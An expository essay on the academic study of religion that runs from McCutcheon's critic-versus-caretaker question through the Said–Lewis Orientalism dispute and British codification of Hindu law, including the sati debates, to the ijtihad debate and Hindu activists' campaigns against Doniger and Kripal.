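*Critics Not Caretakers...The Public Study of Religion 20+ Years In* (Smith, Horii and colleagues, 2024) is a four-way discussion in the *Bulletin for the Study of Religion* that marked the expanded second edition of McCutcheon's book. Two of the four, Leslie Smith and Suzanne Owen, also praise the book on its publisher's page, so the panel was hardly hostile. Smith says there that the book's lasting claim is that scholars of religion have unquestioned authorities of their own. The new edition adds an opening chapter and commentaries meant to show how little the field has changed since 2001,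 which McCutcheon attributes to inertia. McCutcheon (2019) complained that people dismiss his work after reading only a chapter or two, though some of them may have read the rest and disagreed.

### What does Christianity teach about forgiveness?

Suppose a non-Christian counsellor has a Christian client whose brother stole from their mother and has never apologised. The counsellor asks two professors what Christianity teaches about forgiveness, and one of them is a strict critic.

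She asks which Christians he means. In Luke's Gospel, she says, Jesus tells his followers to forgive a brother who repents. In Matthew's he tells Peter to forgive seventy-seven times, or seventy times seven in some translations, and does not mention repentance. She explains that a pastor who wants a complaint to go away will find Matthew more useful, while a victim's lawyer will prefer Luke. She adds that churches where priests hear confessions give their clergy a part in God's forgiveness, and so a kind of power that clergy in other churches lack. She will not say which reading is more Christian or what the client should do.

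The counsellor has learned that telling the client "your religion requires you to forgive him" would take a side. That is useful, but he still doesn't know what to say to her on Tuesday. He should also be careful with the critic's explanations, since a pastor may quote Matthew simply because he believes it.

The second professor is a caretaker. He says that Christianity teaches forgiveness as a free gift, that it heals the person who gives it, and that the client can forgive her brother without ever trusting him again. She could act on this answer, and many Christians would agree with it. But he has left out Luke's mention of repentance and Matthew's warning that God will not forgive people who refuse to forgive others, which is harder to use in therapy. The problem is that he says "Christianity teaches" when he is describing a gentle modern reading that he finds attractive, though he may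 sincerely think the tradition meant this all along. His account could still meet Smith's rule that believers must accept it, since believers who share his taste would approve it.

A scholar like Orsi might draw on a church service to answer. SSRC's *Embodiment in Orthodox Prayer and Spirituality* (2014), a study of Orthodox Christians that draws on Orsi, mentions "ritual forgiveness" alongside fasting as something believers do with their bodies. In many Orthodox parishes, members ask one another's forgiveness in turn on the eve of Lent. Someone who has taken part knows that people say the words to neighbours they have barely met, and perhaps before they feel anything. The question of whether the offender must repent first hardly comes up, because everyone is asking as well as forgiving. Neither of the other professors mentioned this, though it would not help much with a brother who stays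 away from church.

The counsellor can get more out of each professor by asking narrower questions. He can ask the caretaker whose reading he gave and which Christians would reject it. He can ask the critic what each reading would imply for this client. The critic could reply that if Luke's words set a condition, the client need not forgive her brother until he repents, and that if Matthew's words set no condition, she should forgive him now. These are detached statements, which commit the critic to neither reading. McCutcheon might object that singling out two readings already lends them authority. It does lend them a little, so the counsellor should ask the critic how she chose them. If the client belongs to a church, the counsellor should also ask her what her priest or pastor says, since neither professor can tell her what that church expects of her.

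## Western scholarship on Asia and the charge of Orientalism

McCutcheon thinks scholars are too kind to the religions they study. Critics of Western scholarship on Asia have made nearly the opposite complaint, that European specialists described Asian religions in ways that helped Europeans rule the people who practised them. Edward Said, a Palestinian professor of comparative literature at Columbia University, made the charge famous in *Orientalism* (1978). The word had been the ordinary name for the study of Asian languages and texts, but Said used it for Western scholarship that portrays Asian societies in ways that serve Western power.

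### Said's argument and Lewis's reply

Said argued that scholarship, literature and colonial government reinforced one another. Scholars used old texts to portray Islam or the "Oriental mind" as unchanging. Novelists and travellers repeated this portrayal, and officials used it to explain why Egyptians or Indians could not govern themselves. Colonial rule then brought the scholars more manuscripts and more readers. One of Said's examples is the novelist Gustave Flaubert, who met an Egyptian dancer, Kuchuk Hanem, and wrote about her as if she represented Oriental women in general. She never speaks for herself in his account, and Said thought that Western experts had treated most of their subjects this way.

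Others had criticised Orientalists before Said. In 1963 Anouar Abdel-Malek, an Egyptian sociologist living in Paris, charged them with neglecting the work of Asian and African scholars and with caring more about the distant past than about recent history. He also wanted them to use more social science, particularly Marxist social science. Around the same time the Palestinian historian A. L. Tibawi criticised English-speaking specialists on Islam for continuing the missionaries' hostility and dismissing what Muslims believe about the Qur'an. His complaint resembles Wilfred Cantwell Smith's rule that believers must be able to accept what scholars say of them. Said's main addition was the claim that such faults formed a system tied to empire.

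Bernard Lewis, a British-born historian of the Middle East at Princeton and one of Said's targets, answered him four years later in *The Question of Orientalism* (Lewis, 1982). He imagined Greek patriots who denounce classicists as a conspiracy against Greece and insist that only Greeks can teach Greek history. Said had a fair reply to this comparison. Unlike modern classical scholarship, modern Orientalism grew alongside the conquest of the people it studied, as Britain and France acquired their Eastern empires.

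Lewis's list of Said's mistakes was more damaging. Lewis noted that Cambridge founded its chair of Arabic in 1633, long before Britain ruled any Arab country. Said had left out the Germans, who were among the leaders of the field and had no Arab colonies. He discussed Edward Lane's book on the customs of modern Egyptians at length but said little about Lane's great Arabic dictionary. He also wrote that Muslim armies conquered Turkey before North Africa, when in fact they conquered North Africa in the seventh century and Turkey in the eleventh. Lewis's central complaint was that Said had hardly considered whether the Orientalists' findings were correct.

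In a letter to The New York Review of Books that August, Said denied having alleged a conspiracy, an idea he called "idiotic". He said that Muslims correctly perceived modern Orientalism as "a discourse of power", and that governments with designs on Muslim countries still routinely consulted its specialists. He said he had omitted the Germans because he was interested in the two main imperial powers, whose work the Germans had elaborated. Lewis replied that Arabic studies had begun in Germany and Holland as early as in France and earlier than in Britain. If so, empire does not explain why Europeans began studying Arabic, though it may explain much about how some of them later used the language.

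A later overview, also called *Orientalism* (2013), describes Said as a pro-Palestinian activist and Lewis as a conservative commentator who backed various American foreign policy decisions. Each thought the other's scholarship clearly reflected his politics.

### Separating motive from error

Said charges both that scholars wrote to serve power and that what they wrote was false. Either claim can be true without the other, since a spy may compile an accurate dictionary and someone who loves Buddhism may misdate a sutra.

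In *Comparing Religious Ideas* (2006), the philosopher of religion Wesley Wildman discusses how Aristotle compared men, women and slaves by how complete their intellects were. Aristotle concluded that slaves had none of the relevant capacity and that women needed a man's guidance. He strongly wished to justify the society he lived in, apparently without knowing it. But Wildman traces the comparison's errors to false theories about human nature and reproduction, and to Aristotle's failure to see how much social circumstances held women back. The motive helps explain why Aristotle did not check his theories, but showing that they were false still requires looking at women and slaves.

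Said and Lewis had a quarrel of this kind over an Arabic word. In an essay on Islamic ideas of revolution, Lewis wrote that the root of *thawra*, the modern word for revolution, meant to rise up in classical Arabic, "e.g. of a camel". Said took this as a sexual insult to Arabs. Lewis answered that he had followed the classical dictionaries. Said then made a better objection, that the camel example doesn't show what Arabic speakers mean by the word today, and that some of the old dictionaries barely mention the animal or leave it out. Readers can check this objection without knowing Lewis's feelings, but it is only half right, since Lewis's entry went on to say how modern writers use the word.

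In a letter in the same issue of the magazine, Oleg Grabar, a Harvard historian of Islamic art, agreed with Lewis on nearly every point of fact but thought Lewis had missed why so many younger Muslim scholars welcomed Said's book. Grabar said that specialists in the Muslim past had often been tempted to jump from what they knew to an explanation of the present. Nobody asks a historian of medieval cathedrals to explain modern France. This criticism doesn't assume that the scholars had bad motives, and it also applies to anyone who asks an expert on classical Islamic texts what Muslims in Leeds think about divorce.

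By 1988 Said thought the field was improving. In *Orientalism Revisited*, a MERIP interview from that year, he saw a new kind of scholarship beginning and specialists admitting more frankly that Middle Eastern studies were political.

### From pandits' opinions to fixed law in British India

Both critics and admirers of Said can point to British India, where officials needed scholarship to govern. In 1772 Warren Hastings, who ran Bengal for the East India Company, ordered courts to decide disputes over inheritance, marriage, caste and other religious matters by the laws of the Qur'an for Muslims and of the *shastras*, the Sanskrit treatises on duty and law, for Hindus. The British judges could read neither, so pandits (learned Brahmins) and maulvis (Muslim scholars of law) attended the courts and told them what the law was.

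Hastings meant to leave Indians their own laws, which was generous by the standards of conquerors. But his rule assumed that those laws were in books, and that one set of books covered all Hindus. Many Hindus had settled their disputes before caste councils or village elders, following customs that varied by district and that no Sanskrit author had written down.

Pandits gave opinions on particular questions. In 1827, for example, the court at Surat in western India asked whether a woman's surviving son or the widow of her other son, who had died before her, should inherit the house she had received from her father. The pandit replied that the son should. Another pandit, or the same one faced with a different family, might have found reasons to answer otherwise, much as one mufti's fatwa differs from another's.

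The judges disliked this variety and suspected bribery. Sir William Jones, a judge in Calcutta and the most famous Orientalist of his day, complained that the pandits "deal out Hindu law as they please". British officials wanted a written code to check the pandits' advice against. Hastings had already engaged eleven pandits to compile one in Sanskrit. Another scholar translated it into Persian, and Nathaniel Halhed, a young Company employee who could not read Sanskrit, translated the Persian into English as *A Code of Gentoo Laws* (1776). Any English judge who consulted it was relying on a text that no Hindu court had ever used.

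Jones learned Sanskrit to do better. He commissioned a larger digest from the Bengali pandit Jagannatha Tarkapanchanana, and after Jones's death Henry Colebrooke, another Company official, finished the translation in the 1790s. Colebrooke later translated two treatises on inheritance, and the courts came to treat one as the law of Bengal and the other as the law of most of the rest of India. The maulvis' law went through a similar process. Charles Hamilton also worked from Persian for his English version of the *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century manual from Central Asia, which came out in 1791.

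Meanwhile the courts recorded the pandits' opinions, and editors collected and printed them. The Surat opinion about the house reappears in a printed digest with page references to Sanskrit treatises. British judges were used to following precedent, so an opinion that one adviser had given about one family could decide a case between strangers fifty years later. In 1864 the government abolished the advisers' posts, assuming that judges could find the law themselves in the translations and earlier decisions.

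A case from Bengal shows how little a living Hindu scholar's opinion then counted in court. Judges had to decide whether a widow who had inherited her husband's estate lost it if she later became unchaste. Court Kutchehry's *Moneeram Kolita Vs Kery Kolitany* reproduces the reasoning of a judge who rejected the view of Shama Churn, an Indian writer on Hindu law, as having no "independent value of its own". The judge relied on Colebrooke, on decided cases and on what he took to be the express provisions of Hindu law. The losing side appealed to the Privy Council in London. In March 1880, Peacock took up the question of Hindu law "as administered in the Bengal school" in *Moniram Kolita vs Keri Kolitani*. The Privy Council let the widow keep the estate, and did not need to know whether a Bengali village would have done the same.

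Fixed law let litigants better predict the outcome of a case, and bribing the pandit no longer helped. But the officials wrongly believed they had recovered the law Hindus had always lived by, when they and their pandits had assembled much of it themselves.

### What officials asked about widow-burning

The historian Lata Mani examined the questions that officials put to pandits about *sati*, the burning of a widow on her husband's pyre. In 1805 the Company's highest criminal court in Bengal asked its pandit whether the shastras enjoined a woman to burn herself voluntarily with her husband's body or prohibited it, and on what conditions. He replied that the shastras permitted it to women of all four castes, unless the widow was pregnant, ritually unclean or under age, or had infant children.

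The judges had offered him two answers, "enjoined" and "prohibited", and he chose neither. He said that the texts permitted burning, but the instructions that officials based on his reply in 1813 described it as a practice that the Hindu religion recognised and encouraged. Magistrates were to allow a burning when it met the conditions and prevent it otherwise, so they and the police had to decide which burnings were properly Hindu. Their annual reports, which began in 1815, recorded between 500 and 900 burnings a year in the Lower Provinces of Bengal alone, according to Worldcrunch.

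Mani (1998) argues in *Contentious Traditions* that the debate over widow burning became a debate about how to define Hindu tradition, and that the women who burned were marginal to it. Because officials had asked what scripture required, they recorded whatever the pandits answered as scripture, including interpretations and remarks about custom. Nobody had asked why a particular widow was on the pyre or who would inherit if she died.

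The officials who asked the questions also had a stake in the answers. Lord Hastings, a later governor-general and no relation to Warren, admitted that he feared trouble in the Bengal army, which recruited only men of higher caste. Mitta, in *The unapologetic combativeness of 1829 Sati regulation*, quotes him on the danger of suppressing by force a practice "so rooted in the religious belief of the natives". It suited him to learn that the religion encouraged sati, whereas William Bentinck, governor-general at the end of the 1820s, wanted to stop the burnings and preferred the opposite answer. When Bentinck banned the practice on 4 December 1829, the date given in EBSCO's *British Abolish Suttee in India* (2023), he declared that the Hindu religion nowhere made it an imperative duty. The pandit of 1805 could have agreed with that, because officials had used the same finding, that the texts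 permitted burning without requiring it, first to license sati and then to forbid it.

The Sanskrit commentator Nandapandita had already described burning as meritorious but optional, and had listed pregnancy and infant children among the bars to it, so the pandit's answer did not come from the questions. But because the pandit was asked, one scholar's opinion became the rule for every magistrate in Bengal.

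Hindus argued in the same terms. The Bengali reformer Rammohun Roy held that the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, and the lawgiver Manu required widows to live as ascetics, and that these authorities overrode the lesser texts that favoured burning them. The history centre RRCHNM reproduces his tract. His opponents petitioned the governor-general, complaining that Hindus who ate forbidden food with Europeans were misleading him about the law. They wrote that "none but pundits and brahmins" and recognised holy teachers should interpret the sacred books, according to the text on World History Commons. Roy was himself a Brahmin who knew Sanskrit well, so the petitioners were arguing about which learned Hindus the government should believe.

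As a review in Times Higher Education notes, the widow neither speaks nor is really the subject in any of this. The colonial state had made her consent a condition of lawful burning, and Tanika Sarkar argues in *Something like rights?* (2012) that this grim rule led, slowly and indirectly, towards the idea that women had entitlements of their own. The judges' 1805 question had included the word "voluntarily", though they are unlikely to have had women's rights in mind.

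The Book Review India reports that Mani's thesis won wide acclaim and some criticism. Her evidence is strongest on why the officials' file looks as it does. It is weaker on what Hindus outside the courts thought about sati before the British arrived, because far fewer of them left records. The colonial terms of debate have lasted, however. When the novelist Amish Tripathi recently accused the British of exaggerating how common sati was, Mani replied in *Can We Please Center Women When Discussing Sati?* that he was still discussing it as a question of tradition, much as the British had.

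### Did the gate of ijtihad close?

One of the mistaken claims Western scholars have repeated most often about Islamic law is that its jurists stopped reasoning independently. *Ijtihad* is a qualified jurist's independent reasoning from the sources to a ruling, and its opposite, *taqlid*, is the acceptance of what earlier authorities decided. Joseph Schacht, a German-born historian and for decades the leading Western authority on Islamic law, wrote that by about the year 900 jurists of all schools felt they had settled every essential question. He said a consensus then formed that nobody was qualified to reason independently any longer, and that later jurists could only explain and apply what they had inherited. Scholars called this the closing of the gate of ijtihad and used it to explain everything from the law's resistance to government interference to the supposed decline of Muslim civilisation.

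*Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?* (1984), by Wael Hallaq, then at the University of Washington, examined jurists' works in chronological order to see whether they agreed that the gate had closed. Hallaq began with the theory of ijtihad. One common explanation for the closure was that jurists had set the qualifications impossibly high. But al-Ghazali (d. 1111), whose views carried great weight, required a jurist to know about 500 legal verses of the Qur'an and did not ask him to memorise them. A reliable copy of one standard collection of reports about the Prophet's words and actions was enough. To rule on a single question, such as a case of divorce, a jurist needed only the method and the relevant texts. Jurists also held that God would reward an honest attempt once if it was mistaken and twice if it was correct, which suggests that they did not mean to discourage ijtihad.

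Hallaq then turned to practice. He found jurists in the tenth century, after the supposed closure, who openly departed from the founders of their schools. Abu Hasan al-Dariki, who belonged to the school of al-Shafi'i, would think about a question at length and often rule against al-Shafi'i. Challenged about it, he would recite a report going back to the Prophet and say that it was better to follow that. Hallaq found no mention of a closed gate before about 1100. When the phrase did appear, in the twelfth century, jurists could not agree on what it meant, according to the abstract of a later printing of *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?*

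He calls the old view "entirely baseless", which is a little strong. He concedes that nobody founded a lasting new school of law after the early tenth century, and that creative jurists generally presented their ideas as those of an earlier master. Some jurists also worried that ijtihad was dying out. Al-Juwayni, al-Ghazali's teacher, described an age with no one left who could practise it, and said that this "almost fits" his own. Schacht noticed a real change in how jurists presented their work but mistook it for a ban on independent thought.

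*A Critical Analysis of the Schacht's Argument and Contemporary Debates* points out that some Muslim historians of law, like the Europeans, believed the gate of ijtihad had closed, and modern Muslim reformers had their own reason to like the idea, since it let them call for the gate to be reopened. Hallaq, a university scholar, corrected the mistake in an academic journal by reading medieval jurists more carefully than other university scholars had. He did not have to show that Schacht disliked Muslims or served an empire. By 1992 Vogel, in *The Closing of the Door of Ijtihad*, could call the closure an exaggerated idea that had given specialists an excuse to neglect how judges actually applied the law. Hallaq's correction supports Lewis's claim that Orientalists' best critics are their own colleagues, although the error had lasted a long time.

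### World religions on paper

In *The Invention of World Religions* (2005), Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of European thought about religion, applies Said's kind of criticism to the categories used to classify religions. Until the early nineteenth century, Europeans sorted humanity into Christians, Jews, "Mohammedans" and everyone else, whom they called heathens or idolaters. By the early twentieth century, textbooks had replaced this scheme with a list of ten or so world religions, each with its own scriptures, history and territory. Masuzawa argues that the new list, though it looks more generous, kept a European scale of value, because scholars still judged each religion by how far it was universal, as they thought Christianity was, and how far it belonged to one people.

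Philologists had divided languages into families, chiefly the Indo-European or "Aryan" and the Semitic, and Western writers on religion applied the division to the peoples who spoke them. They judged Buddhism favorably because its founder was an Indian who spoke languages related to Greek, and because it had spread across many nations. Islam had also spread across many nations, from Morocco to Java, but scholars tended to describe it as a Semitic religion shaped by the Arabs. This error is easy to establish, since most Muslims were not Arabs and scholars had the means to know it.

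In a 1991 article, "Archaeology and Protestant Presuppositions in the Study of Indian Buddhism", Gregory Schopen, an American specialist in Indian Buddhism, criticised scholars on different grounds. They had preferred scripture to inscriptions and excavated sites as evidence of how early Indian Buddhists lived. The scriptures survived mainly in late manuscripts and set out how monks ought to behave, whereas historians could date many of the numerous inscriptions and sites. According to the scriptures, a monk gives up private property, but inscriptions at monuments such as Sanchi record monks and nuns among the donors who paid for the railings and pillars. The nineteenth-century scholar Georg Bühler noticed this conflict and reasoned that since ascetics could own nothing, they must have begged for the money.

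Bühler may have been right about some of the monks. But his only evidence that they begged was the rule itself, and he used that rule to explain away the best evidence that monks did not keep it. Schopen traced this habit to the Protestant belief that a religion's true form lies in its scripture and that later practice is corruption. This bias came from quarrels among European Christians, so a scholar with no interest in ruling Asia could hold it just as strongly.

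Schopen later showed that the texts themselves were more worldly than their reputation suggested. One version of the Vinaya, the monastic code, includes instructions for monks on how to lend endowment money at interest and what to write in the loan contract. So anyone asking whether Buddhist ethics allows monks to handle money needs to specify whether they mean an ideal, a particular code or what monks did. A professor or monk who has read only the best-known scriptures may be wrong about the code and about what monks did.

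### Asian authors of "Orientalist" portraits

Asians helped Europeans create these portraits, so one cannot correct them simply by asking Asians instead. Brahmins compiled the code that Halhed translated, and Jagannatha wrote Jones's digest. Roy was among the first Hindus to use the English word "Hinduism" in print, and he wanted a Hinduism of ancient texts and one God, which he could defend against missionaries. In Ceylon in 1881, Henry Olcott, an American convert, published a *Buddhist Catechism* modelled on Protestant ones, and the eminent monk Hikkaduve Sumangala certified that it was sound. Generations of Sinhalese schoolchildren learned Buddhism from it.

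Jagannatha, who was on the Company's payroll, had to use terms his colonial rulers would understand, and Roy probably did too. Said's defenders can cite this in reply, but it does not show that either man merely served British interests. Brahmins had thought highly of Sanskrit treatises long before the British came, and they gained authority over other castes when courts treated those treatises as the law of all Hindus. Lincoln's warning that scholars mistake the dominant part of a group for the whole fits this case better than a simple contrast between East and West.

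The critique gives an outsider good reason to ask who commissioned a description, who supplied the information and who was not consulted, but it cannot show by itself that the description is wrong. To correct earlier descriptions, Hallaq had to read the jurists and Schopen had to read the inscriptions. The critique also does not show that a believer would have done better, since the believers whom colonial officials consulted had often taught those officials to look for Hindu ethics in Sanskrit books. Hindu campaigners have since made Said's charge against university scholars such as Wendy Doniger, and they too must say which statements are false.

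## Hindu campaigns against university scholars of Hinduism

Wendy Doniger, a Sanskrit scholar at the University of Chicago, published *The Hindus: An Alternative History* in 2009. She thought that earlier histories had come first from Brahmin men and then from white Protestants. *Hindu Activism and Academic Censorship in India* (Taylor 2014) describes her alternative as full of sex and jokes, and as taking the perspectives of women, outcastes, dogs and horses. Her Hindu critics listed the statements in the book that they thought false, with page numbers.

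### From petition to settlement

In 2010 the Sarasvati Research and Education Trust sponsored an online petition that listed sixteen factual errors and eight offensive statements in the book and asked Penguin to withdraw it and apologise. Outlook reproduces the petition in *The Book Promotes Prejudices And Biases Against Hindus*. About 11,000 people had signed by 2014, according to The Chicago Maroon. In March 2010 a lawyer for Dinanath Batra, who ran a Delhi group called Shiksha Bachao Andolan (Movement to Save Education), also sent Doniger and Penguin a legal notice with 47 numbered points, which Outlook reproduces in *Legal/Demand Notice* (2010).

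The lawyer threatened prosecution, chiefly under section 295A of the Indian Penal Code, which punishes "deliberate and malicious" insults to religion with up to three years in prison. Doniger explains in Sightings' *Looking Back on My Run-in with Censorship in India* that the section dates from 1927, a time of serious conflict between Hindus and Muslims. Batra's group filed a civil suit in 2011. Firstpost's *Penguin to withdraw Wendy Doniger's controversial book The Hindus* also mentions criminal complaints in 2010 and 2013.

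Penguin India fought the case for years before settling with Batra and five other complainants in February 2014. Outlook reported that the publisher agreed to recall the book from India within six months and pulp the copies at its own cost. No court had banned the book, and Doniger says customers bought the remaining copies before Penguin could pulp any, though newspapers described it as banned and pulped. A smaller Indian publisher, Speaking Tiger, later reissued it.

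In its statement, Penguin criticised section 295A and said it had a duty to protect its employees from threats. Taylor thinks fear of violence is a main reason Indian institutions give in so quickly. In 2004, a mob ransacked a research institute in Pune because it had supported the work of James Laine, an American who wrote a book about the Hindu king Shivaji. Doniger first said Penguin's lawyers knew they would lose. A few months later, in her essay *India: Censorship by the Batra Brigade* (2014), she wrote that the lawyers had advised Penguin badly and that the book might not have broken any Indian law.

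Scroll.in reported that Batra next threatened to sue the Aleph Book Company within a week unless it withdrew *On Hinduism*, a collection of Doniger's essays. His group published a list of 33 passages it objected to. Aleph had sold out of the book, and promised to reprint it only after its lawyers and four independent writers and scholars had examined the objections. This was a reasonable way to check dates and translations, but scholars have no special skill in deciding how much offence a Hindu reader should have to tolerate. Datta (2014) thought Aleph naive to expect a compromise from Batra. A reprint reached Delhi bookshops that June, though Taylor could not tell whether Aleph had dealt with the complaints. Batra's group also wanted Doniger to submit her work to a panel in India and apologise, but she told The Chicago Maroon not to expect it.

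### Errors, methods and insults

Some of the objections were about facts, and some of those were right. Doniger gave the title of Gandhi's commentary on the Bhagavad Gita as *Asakti Yoga*, the discipline of attachment, but Gandhi called it *Anasakti Yoga*, the discipline of non-attachment. She wrote that the Sikh teacher Guru Gobind Singh was attending the emperor Aurangzeb in 1708, but Aurangzeb had died in 1707. She described the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the largest Hindu nationalist organisation, as the militant wing of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Batra's lawyer pointed out that the RSS was decades older than the party.

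Other corrections were worse than the text they corrected. The lawyer denied that any Hindu worships horses, which a single horse shrine would disprove. He called it false that women were forbidden to study the Vedas, since women had composed some of the hymns, but a ban could have come later. He also pointed out that Doniger wrote of a "cow" killed at weddings where her earlier translation of the same verse had "cattle". He took this as evidence of malice and suggested that the animal might have been a goat or a deer. The petitioners denied that anyone in Valmiki's *Ramayana*, the Sanskrit epic about Rama, calls Rama's father "addicted to sex", but by their own account Valmiki used a phrase meaning "possessed of passion".

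Non-Hindus can also make and answer objections like these. The disputes over method are harder because they concern which evidence a historian should use and what she may infer from it. The petitioners complained that Doniger interpreted the gods using "widely discredited psychosexual Freudian theories", presented the results as facts and ignored what practising Hindus believe. They called this Orientalism.

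Batra's lawyer wrote that the *linga*, the emblem in which Hindus worship Shiva, is an abstract symbol with no sexual connotations, and that Doniger emphasised only the texts that portray it as an erect penis. But if such texts exist, the symbol has had sexual connotations for some Hindus. His complaint that she was selective is stronger, because a reader who knew only those texts would misunderstand what most worshippers think they are doing.

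The lawyer also objected that Doniger treated all sorts of Sanskrit books as equal to the Vedas, although the Sanskrit epic the *Mahabharata* says that the Vedas prevail when texts conflict. This is a serious rule of Hindu interpretation, and Rammohun Roy relied on a similar one when he argued against widow-burning. But the rule is about which text a Hindu should follow, so it gives historians no reason to leave out the others, just as the supremacy of a constitution doesn't stop a legal historian from reading statutes that violate it. The lawyer further argued that the meaning of the Vedas cannot have changed because their words have not. But the same words can be interpreted differently, as when jurists disagree about how the Qur'an's words on usury apply to savings accounts.

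A third group of objections concerned offence. Batra's side complained that the book's jacket showed Krishna sitting on a naked woman, that Doniger called the *Ramayana* a work of fiction, and that she quoted the Hindu reformer Swami Vivekananda asking for beef. Doniger replied that the Vivekananda quotation was true and well documented, and that Batra objected only to her repeating it. She was right about that passage, but her statement that the lawsuit was not "a matter of truth or falsehood" was unfair to critics who had found real mistakes.

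Each side also attributed the other's views to colonial influence. Batra's lawyer accused Doniger of "Christian Missionary Zeal", though, as Taylor notes, she comes from a secular Jewish family. Doniger traced her opponents' prudishness to the Victorian British and was tempted to call the Hindus who had absorbed it "sepoys", after the Indian soldiers who served the British. She may be right about where the prudishness came from, but Hindus who absorbed it can still spot factual errors, such as a wrong date.

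### The Ramakrishna Order and *Kali's Child*

A more scholarly dispute had begun with Jeffrey Kripal's *Kali's Child* (1995), about the Bengali mystic Ramakrishna. Kripal, an American scholar of religion, used Freudian ideas to argue that Ramakrishna's mystical experiences had a homoerotic side. The American Academy of Religion gave the book a prize. Lele (2025), in *Kali's Child at 30*, recalls that Hindu nationalists burned copies and that Kripal stopped travelling to India because he feared for his safety.

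The monastic Ramakrishna Order, which reveres Ramakrishna, answered the book with a list of page references. Swami Tyagananda, one of its monks, moved to Boston in 1998 and had duties at Harvard. According to American Vedantist, he found that American academics had taken up the book's claims. He and the nun Pravrajika Vrajaprana produced a 124-page photocopied rebuttal, subtitled "Didn't Anyone Check the Documentation?"

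One disputed passage describes a vision that Ramakrishna's mother had in front of a temple of Shiva. In Kripal's translation, she saw a divine light come out of "the great limb of Shiva", which he took to be the linga in the temple. Tyagananda (2000), in *Kali's Child Revisited*, replied that the Bengali has *sri-anga*, which he translated as "holy image", and called Kripal's version a fabrication. *Anga* can mean a limb or a body, so "limb" is a possible translation, but *sri* is an honorific and does not mean "great". Both men thought the light came from the linga, but Kripal's translation hints at a penis, which the Bengali phrase does not.

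Tyagananda added that in a lifetime of worshipping Shiva he had never thought of a penis when he looked at a linga, and that millions of Hindus could say the same. This is strong evidence of what the linga means to them by Wilfred Cantwell Smith's rule, but weaker evidence of what a nineteenth-century storyteller had in mind. Tyagananda's argument from the Bengali is better on that question.

Tyagananda made dozens of similar points. For example, Kripal wrote that Ramakrishna compared sexual abstinence to the sacrifice of a spotless black goat, and connected the beheading with cutting off the powers of the penis. Tyagananda checked the passage and found Ramakrishna saying that a monk, like a goat fit for sacrifice, must not have even a slight blemish. Elsewhere, Kripal used a story about Ramakrishna and a prostitute to support his theory, then admitted in an endnote about 300 pages later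 that he doubted it had happened. Tyagananda also noticed that Kripal cited one Bengali biography by section numbers that appear only in its English translation, and concluded that Kripal could not really read the original. The section numbers are suspicious but not conclusive, since a scholar might use them for his readers' convenience.

Kripal said he had read the critique with "a mixture of embarrassment, sadness, and hope". According to the encyclopedia article *Kali's Child*, he granted that there were errors, which he could correct, but said that many of the supposed errors were differences of interpretation, and he accused Tyagananda of "textual literalism". Kripal was entitled to separate errors from differences of interpretation, since no dictionary can settle whether a mystic's trances had an erotic element. But an interpretation built on many small readings gets weaker each time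 one of them turns out to be wrong, so besides correcting the errors, he needed to show how much of his argument was left without them.

The two sides fought hardest over *kamini-kanchana*, Ramakrishna's phrase for what a spiritual seeker should avoid. Earlier translators rendered it as "women and gold", and Kripal as "lover-and-gold". According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Most Versatile of Mystics*, the two monastics said that the phrase stood for lust and greed, and that Kripal's translation made Ramakrishna look afraid of sexualised women. Kripal argued that translators who treated "women" as merely a symbol were helping to conceal Ramakrishna's homosexuality. Readers who do not know Bengali can hardly judge between them, and the monastics complained that most of the academics who had praised Kripal's book could not read Bengali either.

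Jeanne Openshaw, a Cambridge researcher, doubted Kripal's method without defending anyone's faith. In her review, *The mystic and the rustic*, she wrote that many heterosexual Bengali men share the traits that Kripal read as homoerotic. She added that men in rural Bengal prize celibacy and may try to see women as mothers because women attract them. She thought that Kripal's sources could never have shown Ramakrishna's sexual orientation. In December 2000, a contributor to a mailing list for Indologists, in a message titled *Integrity of academia*, asked colleagues to read both the book and the rebuttal before treating the quarrel as "amateur versus professional".

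That was good advice. Tyagananda's critique carried weight because he could read the sources and said where to find each passage. His rank as a monk did not oblige Kripal to accept anything, and few Hindus outside his order would have felt bound by it either. He also had an obvious stake in Ramakrishna's reputation.

### Malhotra's essays and the California textbooks

Lele describes Rajiv Malhotra, a New Jersey businessman, as the most visible leader of the critics who followed. In essays published online from 2002, Malhotra argued that Doniger, her students and their colleagues used Freud to belittle Hindu gods and saints, and that they reviewed one another's work without hearing from the community they described. The second complaint has some merit when the reviewers do not know the language.

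Malhotra has also been accused of misrepresentation himself. Anantanand Rambachan, a Hindu professor of religion, lists thirteen "myths" about his own work in *Untangling The False Knots In Rajiv Malhotra's Indra's Net*. Malhotra had traced Rambachan's scholarship to Western assumptions. Rambachan replied that his dissertation opens with an account of his Hindu upbringing, which Malhotra had overlooked.

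Hindus reacted to these books in different ways. Paul Courtright's Indian publisher withdrew his study of the elephant-headed god Ganesha after protests over its Freudian passages, and some Hindus sent him death threats. Chakravarthi Ram-Prasad, a lecturer in Indian religions, wrote to Times Higher Education that many others had publicly supported Courtright's right to his views and countless more did not think the matter serious. He was also irritated that Western academics got angry when anyone questioned their freedom to say what they pleased about another culture.

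In 2005 two groups, the Vedic Foundation and the Hindu Education Foundation, persuaded a California state committee to approve changes to school textbooks. Some changes moved events in Indian history to earlier dates, and others removed or played down references to caste, untouchability and the status of women. Prominent historians of India protested, and some Hindu Americans testified on their side.

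Doniger wrote that the scholars won, that the state rejected most of the changes, and that a federal court later ruled "resoundingly" against the Hindu groups. Murali Balaji, education director of the Hindu American Foundation, replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that two lawsuits had both ended in partial victories for the plaintiffs and that California had adopted most of the edits. Doniger answered that she had written "most, not all". They still disagreed about whether the state had rejected or adopted most of the edits, which could be settled by comparing the proposed changes with the printed books.

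Doniger and Balaji agreed more than their tone suggested. Doniger said that textbooks exaggerated the abuses of caste and paid too little attention to the rest of Hinduism, and Balaji said that such textbooks had led to years of bullying in schools. It is reasonable to object to a textbook that reduces Hinduism to caste, but a textbook that left caste out would also misinform pupils. The history of caste does not belong only to professors or to one group of Hindus, since people whom other Hindus treated as untouchable have a stake in how schools teach it.

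### Lay activists and the right to object

Almost none of these campaigners were clergy. Malhotra was a businessman, and newspapers usually called Batra a retired headmaster. Taylor thinks this description understates the importance of Batra, who had been an RSS activist for seventy years and had headed its network of 13,000 schools and colleges. But running schools does not give anyone authority to rule on Hindu doctrine. Doniger noticed that the lawsuit put insults to India's freedom fighters ahead of insults to the gods, and concluded that nationalism mattered more to Batra than piety.

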